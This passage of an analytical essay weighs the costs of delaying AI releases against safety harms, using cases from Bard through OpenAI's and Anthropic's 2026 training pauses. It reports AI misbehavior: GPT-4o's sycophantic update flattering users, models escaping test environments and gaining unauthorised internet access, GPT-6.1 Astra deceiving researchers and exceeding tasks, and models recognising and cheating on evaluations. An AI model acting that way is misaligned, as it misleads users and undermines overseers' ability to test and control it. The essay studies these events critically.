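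Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) measures spending instead. It puts Anthropic's share of business spending on APIs at 55%, up from 40% a year earlier, OpenAI's at 31%, up from 27%, and Google's at 9%, down from 21%. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so it benefits when Anthropic looks dominant. It also estimates that all business spending on using AI grew 5.4-fold in the same period. If API spending grew as fast, Google's API sales more than doubled despite its smaller share.

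There is less evidence on consumers. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study by Mark Egan and three co-authors that used American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Only 2.9% of the consumers in the data paid for any of these services in April 2026, and those who did often switched or canceled. Frequent switching makes a delay riskier for a leading company, but it also gives a late company a chance to win customers back.

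### When a delay is cheap and when it is expensive

Low switching costs hurt a company most when a rival sells a clearly better model. Demirer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each remained the most capable model for roughly a year, whereas by 2025 new models took the lead more often and by smaller margins. If a rival's launch will end a model's lead on a fixed date, a month's delay removes a twelfth of a one-year lead but a quarter of a four-month lead. The smaller margins partly offset this, because customers have less reason to switch to a slightly better model.

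Many customers don't need the best model. According to Fortune (2026), frontier models' share of business usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. These models still accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, by Kharazian's figures, so a delay affects a larger share of revenue than of usage.

Long contracts should make a short delay cheaper, because a buyer committing for a year has little reason to choose a worse supplier just because the better one's next model is four weeks late. If yearly contracts are spread evenly over the calendar, only about one customer in twelve can leave in a given month, but each one that leaves is gone for a year. The expected loss would therefore be about the same as under monthly contracts if customers were equally likely to leave. A short delay could still be expensive if a large customer's decision falls within it. Neither the OpenRouter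 data nor Ramp's show how long AI contracts run, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

The company also needs enough computers to serve the customers it wins. When OpenAI launched Astra, it at first gave access to only a handful of business customers while it added capacity. A week later, in September 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it could not meet demand, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*. OpenAI had also paused sign-ups for its $20 plan in November 2023. Its computing capacity grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025 but still fell short of demand again.

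If OpenAI had launched Astra in August, it might have run out of capacity that month. Its computers would already have been serving older models to paying customers, so launching earlier would have gained it only the difference in price between Astra's work and the work it displaced. This reduces the cost of a delay but does not remove it, since OpenAI kept selling its cheaper plans and API access throughout. An earlier launch also would not have helped buyers who needed their data stored in the European Union, because OpenAI did not offer Astra with storage there (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*).

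A launch can also disappoint. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* describes slower business uptake of Anthropic's Fable 5 than expected, and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* calls its adoption mediocre. If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5 by a month, its finance staff would have measured the loss against a sales forecast that was too high. Nobody would have discovered the error, because the staff would have attributed the missing sales to the delay.

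### OpenAI's slowdown as a test

OpenAI had paused some training runs by September 2026, and it withdrew a release in October. If such decisions are expensive, OpenAI should have done worse afterward than its rivals.

In the October figures, OpenAI's share of business customers did not grow, while Anthropic's rose by 1.1 percentage points. But spending on tokens rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and only 0.5% at Anthropic. The customer figures could be used to argue that caution was costly, and the spending figures to argue the opposite.

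Neither difference isolates the effect of the withdrawal. OpenAI had already done worse than Anthropic on Ramp's customer measure in July and August. In October, the average price of a token fell by 21%, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, raised its share of business customers from 4.1% to 6.3%. A business with a subscription would also count as a customer whether or not OpenAI released anything that month. The withdrawal could have kept some businesses from becoming OpenAI customers, but one month of data is not enough to distinguish that from the existing trend.

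The training pauses are even harder to assess, because a pause affects sales only when a later model is late or worse than planned. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety slowdown and its freeze on $200 sign-ups became news in the same week. A fall in new subscribers that month could have come from the freeze rather than the slowdown.

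Share prices might have been more informative, since they respond within minutes and reflect losses that investors expect years ahead. But OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so there is no daily price to compare before and after the announcement. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, but its share price depends on too many other things to be a good substitute.

### What investors punish

Evidence from other industries suggests that investors dislike delays. In a 1997 study, Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal examined American companies that had announced that a new product would be late. The announcements lowered the companies' market value by about 5% on average. That drop is much larger than a few weeks of lost sales would usually justify, probably because investors also see a delay as a sign that the product has problems. A voluntary delay for safety testing might therefore have a smaller effect,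 if investors believed the company's explanation.

Investors can also punish a bad launch. In February 2023, Google published an advertisement for its new chatbot, Bard, in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. After Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8%, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

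The mistake probably caused only part of the fall. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine on 7 February, and Google's event the next day gave few details about when its technology would reach users. Some investors may have sold because Google seemed to be behind, in which case the fall reflected Google's lateness as well as its carelessness. Either way, investors were reacting to Google's expected profits and not to public harm, since the false claim about the telescope hurt hardly anyone.

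These reactions matter more to a gatekeeper who owns shares. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, put Anthropic's value in its planned stock market listing at $1.4 trillion. A 1% fall would be $14 billion, far more than a month's delay is likely to cost in sales. Fear of the market's reaction could push executives to release a model even when they expect customers to wait. It could also make them more careful, because a fall as steep as Alphabet's would cost Anthropic's shareholders over $100 billion.

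### The cost of one month

The data are not enough to estimate what a one-month delay costs, because no study has measured how many customers a company would have had if it had released on time. Rough scenarios for OpenAI can still show what different assumptions imply. They start from Rike and Buchanan's figure of $10 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, or about $3.3 billion a month.

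| Assumption | Revenue lost |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's computers are fully occupied, older models sell at the same price, and customers wait | About zero |
| Revenue misses one month of growth at October's rate of 2.1%, then catches up | $70 million |
| OpenAI misses a gain in customers as large as Anthropic's in October, and those customers stay away for a year | $1.1 billion |

The third scenario treats 1.1 percentage points as 2.7% of OpenAI's customers and assumes that they spend as much as the rest. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so losing a few large customers could cost more than this scenario estimates. All three amounts are revenue, and the lost profit would be smaller because serving customers is expensive. Much of the $1.1 billion would also go to rivals.

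The choice of scenario can decide whether a company waits. In the earlier example of a $50 billion harm of which the company pays 5%, a $70 million delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of harm by 2.8 percentage points. If the delay costs $1.1 billion, the probability would have to fall by more than 40 points. A gatekeeper who has only the sales department's forecast of the loss may therefore refuse a worthwhile delay.

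## AI releases that went ahead despite doubts

Google learned how a delay can hurt a company when a smaller competitor released a chatbot first. In January 2020, Google researchers described Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. Two of its creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public try it. Executives refused because Meena did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, the Wall Street Journal later reported. De Freitas and Shazeer left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google gave outsiders only limited access to Meena's successor, LaMDA.

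### Google before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google responded with a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten Google's search business, as Goldman (2025) recalls. At a staff meeting that December, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, still defended a slower approach. He argued that Google had more reputation to lose than a startup because people expect its answers to be true, CNBC reported. A month later, according to the New York Times, Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and to create a "green lane" for quicker reviews.

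Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg reported the following month that employees who tried it before the release had called it a "pathological liar". Members of an internal review team judged that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, but their manager, Jen Gennai, reportedly overruled them. Gennai said that the decision was not hers alone and that a group of senior leaders had approved Bard as a limited experiment.

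Chatbots had much the same faults in 2023 as in 2020. The main change was that Google visibly had more to lose by waiting, which raised *C* in the earlier notation. ChatGPT probably also reduced the damage a mistake would do to Google, because millions of people had seen a chatbot make things up and had kept using it. With ChatGPT already public, releasing Bard also added less risk than releasing Meena would have in 2020. A company that judged all this correctly could have refused to release in 2020 and released in 2023, so the reversal is only weak evidence of bias, though it is good evidence that a rival's launch changes decisions.

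This kind of product reached the market despite the earlier caution. Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. In 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire its founders. That October, a mother in Florida sued both companies over the suicide of her son, who had talked with a Character.AI chatbot for months.

### Nine days for GPT-4o

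OpenAI scheduled the launch of GPT-4o for May 13, 2024, so that it would come a day before Google was due to present new AI features at its developer conference. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, interviewed current and former employees about the launch. Safety staff had nine days to assess the model, according to one source, and worked more than 20 hours a day. They asked the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, for more time. She had sometimes postponed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change.

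These were the first big tests under OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported that staff compressed them into a week and that OpenAI sent invitations to a launch party before testing began. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was "squeezed" and the team did not want to repeat the experience. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners.

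GPT-4o received more testing than that one week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) records that outside experts looked for faults in the model from early March to late June. The total effort is reassuring, but the last six weeks of it came after the launch.

In April, OpenAI's testing team and company leaders also agreed that if the test results were alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI could then reject the new version without missing the launch date, losing only the difference in quality. This is a sensible way to reduce the delay cost, but it works only if the tests finish in time to reveal problems before launch. One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said that staff had not fully completed or verified the tests by launch day.

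In its preliminary assessment, the safety team judged GPT-4o safe to release. OpenAI rated the model's ability to persuade people as a "medium" risk, and its framework at the time prohibited releasing anything rated "high". After the launch, a researcher told colleagues that the correct rating might be "high". OpenAI attributes the higher scores in later tests to a flaw in those tests. Outsiders cannot determine which rating was correct, but if it was "high", the hurried assessment made an error that changed the release decision.

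OpenAI added that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely, which gave it confidence in its assessment. That record is some evidence against the risk of a sudden disaster, but little evidence about persuasion, because a small shift in the opinions of millions of people would not produce an incident that OpenAI could count.

A few months later, OpenAI finished training o1, a model for harder reasoning problems, while it was raising up to $7 billion. A source told Kahn and colleagues that the chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted a quick release to show investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Some staff thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough, and many teams under Murati considered it unready. OpenAI overruled them and released a preview in September 2024, while staff continued post-training they would normally have finished first. Two members of the board's safety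 committee said the company had tested o1 rigorously and released it safely.

A delay that endangered the funding could have cost far more than a month of sales. But it is unclear whether investors would have withdrawn over a delay of a few weeks, and the available accounts do not mention anyone at OpenAI estimating that risk.

### The update that users liked

Evidence about the GPT-4o update of April 2025 comes from OpenAI, which made the release decision, as well as from its critics. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week by then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and most of them got GPT-4o by default. OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year.

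OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the next update went wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer scores them using several reward signals for qualities such as accuracy or safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and some other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The model became sycophantic, pleasing users by praising them, confirming their doubts, or encouraging anger and rash decisions.

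Before launching the update, OpenAI tested it on prepared sets of questions and ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Both gave generally good results. Experienced staff also talked with the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some felt its behavior was slightly off.

OpenAI did not test for sycophancy when deciding whether to release the model, although it had discussed the risk for some time and had written principles instructing the model to avoid it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered deliberate misuse. Staff used tests for other faults, such as deception, more to track progress than to stop a release.

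Some experts had a bad feeling about an OpenAI update that had good scores, and the company had to decide whether to hold it back. It released the update, mainly because users in the A/B test had liked it. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the answers from the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter users and prolong the conversation.

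The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, staff had identified the problem before the launch and lacked only a measurement of it.

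Waiting would have meant giving up little compared with the other cases. Users would have kept the March version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI would have missed out on some extra daily use and a few improvements, such as more recent information. Neither account mentions a deadline or a rival's launch. OpenAI considered the change so minor that it did not plan to announce it proactively.

Even a careful A/B test could have missed the most serious harm. After a later model came out, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause these symptoms. But suppose, hypothetically, that a new version makes them 10% more common and also raises the share of people who return each day from 50% to 51%. OpenAI tests it by comparing 100,000 people who use the new version with 100,000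 who don't.

| | Old version | New version | Difference | Typical difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People who return daily** | 50,000 | 51,000 | 1,000 | about 220 |
| **People with signs of psychosis or mania** | 70 | 77 | 7 | about 12 |

The rise in daily use is clear, but the rise in symptoms is smaller than the usual random variation. If all of ChatGPT's users got the new version, about 56,000 more people would show symptoms. In April 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it did not have the symptom figures.

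Some of the harm could also have counted as a benefit, because a company that measures success by how many people return each day will count someone who depends on its chatbot as a satisfied user. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't establish that heavy use is harmful, since troubled people may use chatbots more.

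OpenAI completed the launch on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising everything, including one person's mock proposal for a soggy cereal cafe. By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

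The previous version, the March update known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in math, science and coding. The company knew about the sycophancy when it made this second decision. The decision may still have been reasonable, since hundreds of millions of people got better answers, but once again OpenAI could measure what it would lose by being more careful and not the harm it would prevent.

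GG remained in use after the public complaints died down. In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, a new default model that validated users less and pushed back against delusions. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are not specific to the April update, and nobody has calculated how many a different version would have prevented.

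Among the known cases, the April launch is the best evidence of misjudgment, because OpenAI itself suffered from the complaints and would presumably have waited a few weeks to avoid them. A competing explanation is that the product team had come to treat daily use as an important measure of success. If its members' careers depended on daily use, they had a personal reason to trust that measure, but neither account describes how OpenAI paid or promoted them.

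OpenAI afterward added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let behavior problems block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative.

### Days instead of months

Two weeks before the April update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The report drew on accounts from eight people who had tested models as OpenAI staff or as outsiders, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 and discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. One current tester called the new schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

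METR says it received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before the release. It also described its tests of o3, a later reasoning model, as brief, but *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* carries a correction that this did not mean METR had less time than for o1. The six months of testing for GPT-4 may also be an unusually high standard, because that model was a large advance and OpenAI was releasing new models far less often.

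OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. Suppose, hypothetically, that testers need two months on average to find a dangerous capability and are equally likely to succeed on any day. They would find it 95% of the time in six months, but only 11% of the time in one week. Working ten times as fast would raise their one-week chance to 69%, and they would have to work about 26 times as fast to match the six-month chance. A speedup of that size is possible for tests made up of prepared questions. But automated tests, which the April update passed, mainly find faults that somebody thought to test for.

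Automation also helps less with experiments that need new data and outside experts. Testers can give a model extra training on dangerous material, such as biology that would help someone make a weapon, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI had committed to specialized tests for such misuse, but the Financial Times found that it had run tests of this kind only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI replied that no standard requires such training and that it publishes its methods.

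Another complaint was that testers often get an unfinished version, which developers then continue to change. OpenAI says these versions are nearly identical to the final ones. Companies that release models every few weeks can also argue that each new model differs little from the last and needs less testing. But the April 2025 changes to GPT-4o had seemed minor to the people who made them, and small changes can add up quickly. On OpenAI's own test of professional work, GPT-5 matched or beat human experts 38.8% of the time in August 2025, and GPT-5.2 did so 70.9% of the time in December.

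A company can also fix a fault after release, as OpenAI did within days when users complained about HH. This is a good argument for releasing a model when people notice the fault quickly, the company can withdraw the model, and little damage happens in the meantime. The argument is much weaker for faults that help attackers or slowly make people dependent. OpenAI replaced HH in April with GG, an earlier version that had been in use since March.

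Some outside testers were still complaining in July 2026, saying they now got days instead of weeks to test a model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Many had to share one connection to a model with other testers, and its usage limits slowed them down further. Models had also become better at recognizing tests and cheating on them, so testers had to do more work to reach the same confidence. Axios does not say how many testers it asked or how many had enough time.

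Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model can do harm during training or internal tests, so release is no longer the decisive moment. If companies let outsiders test models earlier, as some evaluators propose, a short testing period just before release would matter less.

### The code red of December 2025

OpenAI declared a code red over competition from Google in December 2025, three years after Google had declared one over ChatGPT. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, which led many public rankings, and ChatGPT was reportedly losing traffic. On December 1, Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and delay other work, including agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*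 (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that side projects such as the video generator Sora were to stop for eight weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

Accounts differ on whether competition brought the release forward. Insiders said that OpenAI had planned it for later in December and moved it up, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. Business customers had been testing the model for several weeks, as Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have finished the model in November and still moved its launch up by a week or two.

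Some employees reportedly asked for a later date, but *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* says only that they wanted more time to improve the model, not that they had safety concerns. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety procedures, and that GPT-5.2 was better than its predecessors on nearly every safety measure. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that a rival can affect a launch date, but not that OpenAI dismissed a warning about harm.

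The pressure to increase use was at least as strong as in April. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, had declared a "code orange" and circulated a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The code red memo then called for "better use of user signals", which Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* warns could make the models more sycophantic. OpenAI was better prepared by then because it had tests for sycophancy, but if they missed a new form of flattery, the usage data would again favor releasing the model.

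On the day GPT-5.2 came out, a new lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a murder and suicide in Connecticut. The deaths had happened in August, after conversations with an earlier model. OpenAI will have replaced that model several times by the time a court decides who was responsible.

### The cost of objecting

In most of these cases, somebody inside the company objected and lost. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila, helps explain why. It draws on interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development. The interviews describe the industry before most companies had safety frameworks, not as it is today.

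The workers struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organized around product launches. Managers set numerical goals, but the workers could rarely quantify the harm they wanted to prevent, a problem described by the multitask model. Companies also reorganized their teams often, so a worker who had won one product team's trust might have to start again with another. Workers who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially those from marginalized groups.

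Such a worker may annoy colleagues and lose a promotion by asking for a delay, while any benefit goes to strangers who will never know about it. Some concerns will therefore never reach the gatekeeper, much as the test pilot's result apparently never reached Boeing's chief engineer.

Outside testers have a similar problem. No law required the companies in the Axios article to give them access to a model before its release, and the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies. A tester who complains too loudly about having only a few days may get no access next time.

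Objectors are not always right. Some OpenAI employees told Kahn and colleagues that they were glad about the departure of coworkers they considered too worried about safety to ever release a product. If a few people object to every launch, an objection alone is weak evidence that a model is not ready. It would help more to know how often the same people had objected before and what happened after those launches, but no company has published such a record.

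### What the known cases leave out

These cases have the same weakness as the accident investigations, because journalists heard about them through users' complaints or employees who talked. Murati's earlier postponements came to light only because she later refused one. Although companies do sometimes hold back publicly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, the known cases can't be used to estimate how often companies release a model despite doubts.

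These accounts also come mostly from one company, OpenAI, which has had many departures and heavy press coverage, so its rivals may have had similar arguments that nobody reported. Many of the sources are anonymous, and some had left after disagreements with management. The companies' replies are no more neutral, since OpenAI was facing lawsuits and raising money while it defended its tests.

Competition seems to have affected the release dates of Bard, GPT-4o and probably GPT-5.2, but doubts could be overruled without it, since the April update had no rival's launch to beat. The externality may have contributed to all of the releases, because users would bear much of any harm. It doesn't explain well why OpenAI failed to foresee that people would find HH irritating, since that hurt the company at once. Only the restored version, GG, met the conditions under which an externality should matter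 most: a known fault, few complaints and some users who might suffer badly.

Personal rewards are the hardest to assess. Altman wanted to impress investors and Turley wanted more daily users, but these were also the company's goals, and none of the accounts describes a bonus or promotion that depended on a launch. The accounts also leave out the gatekeepers' private estimates of the risk. If OpenAI had written down in April 2025 how likely it thought a rollback was, its later record could have shown whether it was unlucky or had misjudged the risk.

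## AI releases and training runs held back in 2026

OpenAI made most of the releases described in the last section, but in 2026 it also twice stopped parts of its training and withdrew a model weeks before its planned launch. Anthropic withheld one model from the general public and postponed the training of another. These decisions suggest that visible delay costs do not always outweigh diffuse harm costs.

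A company that refuses to release a model it could sell starts losing sales at once. Pausing training costs it money only months later, when some future model is late or worse than it would have been, and by then nobody can tell how much of the loss was due to the pause. Because this delay cost is more diffuse, a training pause should be easier to approve than refusing a release. The pause also protects against damage a model could do during its own development, whereas refusing a release keeps the model away from attackers and careless users.

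| 2026 | Stage | What the company held back | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **April** | Release | Claude Mythos Preview, for the general public | Access for selected partners |
| **July–August** | Training | Two weeks of reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller runs, and the release of Astra on September 3 |
| **September 20–October 1** | Training | OpenAI's most capable models | The release of GPT-6.1 Sol |
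| **September 28** | Release | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | GPT-6.1 Sol a day later, GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November |
| **November 30** | Training | Anthropic's next pretraining run, until at least January | Sales of its existing models |

### From Mythos Preview to the November delay

The restriction on Mythos Preview came first. It was only a partial refusal, because selected partners still had access. Commey pointed out that controlled access in general lets a company earn money and collect data. Anthropic's delay cost was therefore smaller than it would have been under a full refusal.

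OpenAI's first slowdown followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. On August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, which had not been involved in the break-in. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a stop to any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules.

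On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Work on customer products continued (Fortune, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI still expected to launch a new model soon and that the pause would affect later releases (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, Yicai). About two weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI began selling Astra, the first model it had rated as critical for hacking.

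In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models until October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which puts its start at September 20. The pause also covered evaluations and these models' tool use.

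OpenAI used the time to test its defenses. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and barred internet access before training resumed. The agents also found a flaw in data compression software that many other organizations use. Its maintainers have since published a corrected version, so outsiders can see a benefit of this delay, which is unusual.

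OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, while training was still paused. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. In internal tests, it had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

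Journalists disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or canceled the model. Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was delaying it, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, also expected delays. Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal, and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, citing the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had canceled it. The distinction matters more for the historical record than for customers, who got a better model when GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. That was roughly two to six weeks after the planned date, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have launched.

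OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, during its training pause and within a day of the withdrawal. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) notes that this model also had a critical rating for hacking. OpenAI's rules allow the release of such a model if it has safeguards. But a reader who saw only the headline about the pause could easily have thought that OpenAI had stopped releasing models with dangerous capabilities.

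On November 30, Anthropic CEO Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of learning from text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the delay was meant to address safety and security concerns. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using certain new models to improve their successors.

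### Whether a victim made the difference

These decisions may still mostly fit the original thesis. Companies may have held back only once the harm, like the delay, had become visible, with a date, a victim and a responsible party. The Hugging Face break-in had all three, and nobody could blame it on another company's model or an unknown attacker.

The order of events at OpenAI fits this explanation well. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and safety researchers had warned for years that capable agents might escape their test environments. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the runs it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. After the break-in, it required monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the incident had begun a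 wider change in how the companies thought about building larger models (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*).

That sequence is also what one would expect if the company had simply learned from the incident. Suppose a gatekeeper thinks it equally likely that agents have a 1% or a 20% chance of breaking out during a large training run, for an average of 10.5%. After one break-out, the higher figure is 20 times as likely as the lower one, and the average rises to about 19%. An unbiased gatekeeper would therefore become much more careful after an incident, even if it got no publicity. To distinguish learning from a reaction to publicity, a researcher would need to check whether OpenAI slowed down as much after an equally informative failure that stayed private.

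OpenAI's slowdown of Astra on August 7 comes closest to a delay prompted by test results alone. The results were the immediate cause, and the model had not hurt anyone. But the slowdown came only weeks after the break-in, and OpenAI cites both the results and the break-in as reasons. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, during a series of public incidents. Neither decision shows what OpenAI would have done without the incidents.

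Anthropic's decisions fit the explanation less well. It restricted Mythos Preview in April, before the summer's incidents. In November, Amodei stressed that the training delay was proactive and that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. If that is right, a company can hold back even when no victim has been identified.

Amodei's statement rules out a specific trigger, but the incidents reported over the previous five months may together have influenced his decision. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

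Anthropic's behavior in August is better evidence against the explanation. Its incidents had dates, victims and a responsible company, yet on August 14 it said that the safeguards described in a 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI announced a pause four days later. Anthropic may have considered its problem easier to fix, because its agents had used access that staff gave them by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had escaped from their test environment. Even so, visible harm did not lead Anthropic to pause, and it did not keep OpenAI from releasing the first Astra less than two months after the break-in.

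Visibility probably affected when OpenAI acted, but a company can hold back without a visible victim and can carry on after one.

### Harm that the company pays for

A simpler explanation is that the companies were protecting themselves. An agent that lies to its users and opens applications without permission is a poor product. If a business asks an agent to update a spreadsheet and it also changes the access rights, the business will complain the same day and may stop paying. Much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI itself, so it had a commercial reason to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra even if it cared nothing about outsiders. OpenAI had already seen how users react to model behavior they dislike after its sycophantic update of April 2025.

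The same applies to break-ins by a company's own agents, because the victims know whom to hold responsible. When customers misuse a released model, the company pays for much less of the damage, so a delay must reduce the risk by more to break even. A company that judges both risks perfectly may therefore pause training to prevent a break-in but still release a model with dangerous abilities.

In late September, OpenAI withheld Astra, a model that disobeyed its users. A day later it released Sol, which had a critical rating for hacking, where much of the harm would fall on people who aren't OpenAI's customers. These decisions suggest that OpenAI gives less weight to harm that falls on others, but the comparison is rough. OpenAI may have had good safeguards against misuse of Sol and no good way yet to make Astra obey. If so, a company that counted all the harm would have made the same two decisions.

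The companies also had to keep their staff. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and other senior people who worked on safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. He also regarded the pause as a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, which is compatible with wanting to keep staff. A resignation is a specific loss that a company can identify, so it makes a consequence of carelessness visible inside the company before anyone outside is hurt.

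### Politics, stock listings, computers and a lead

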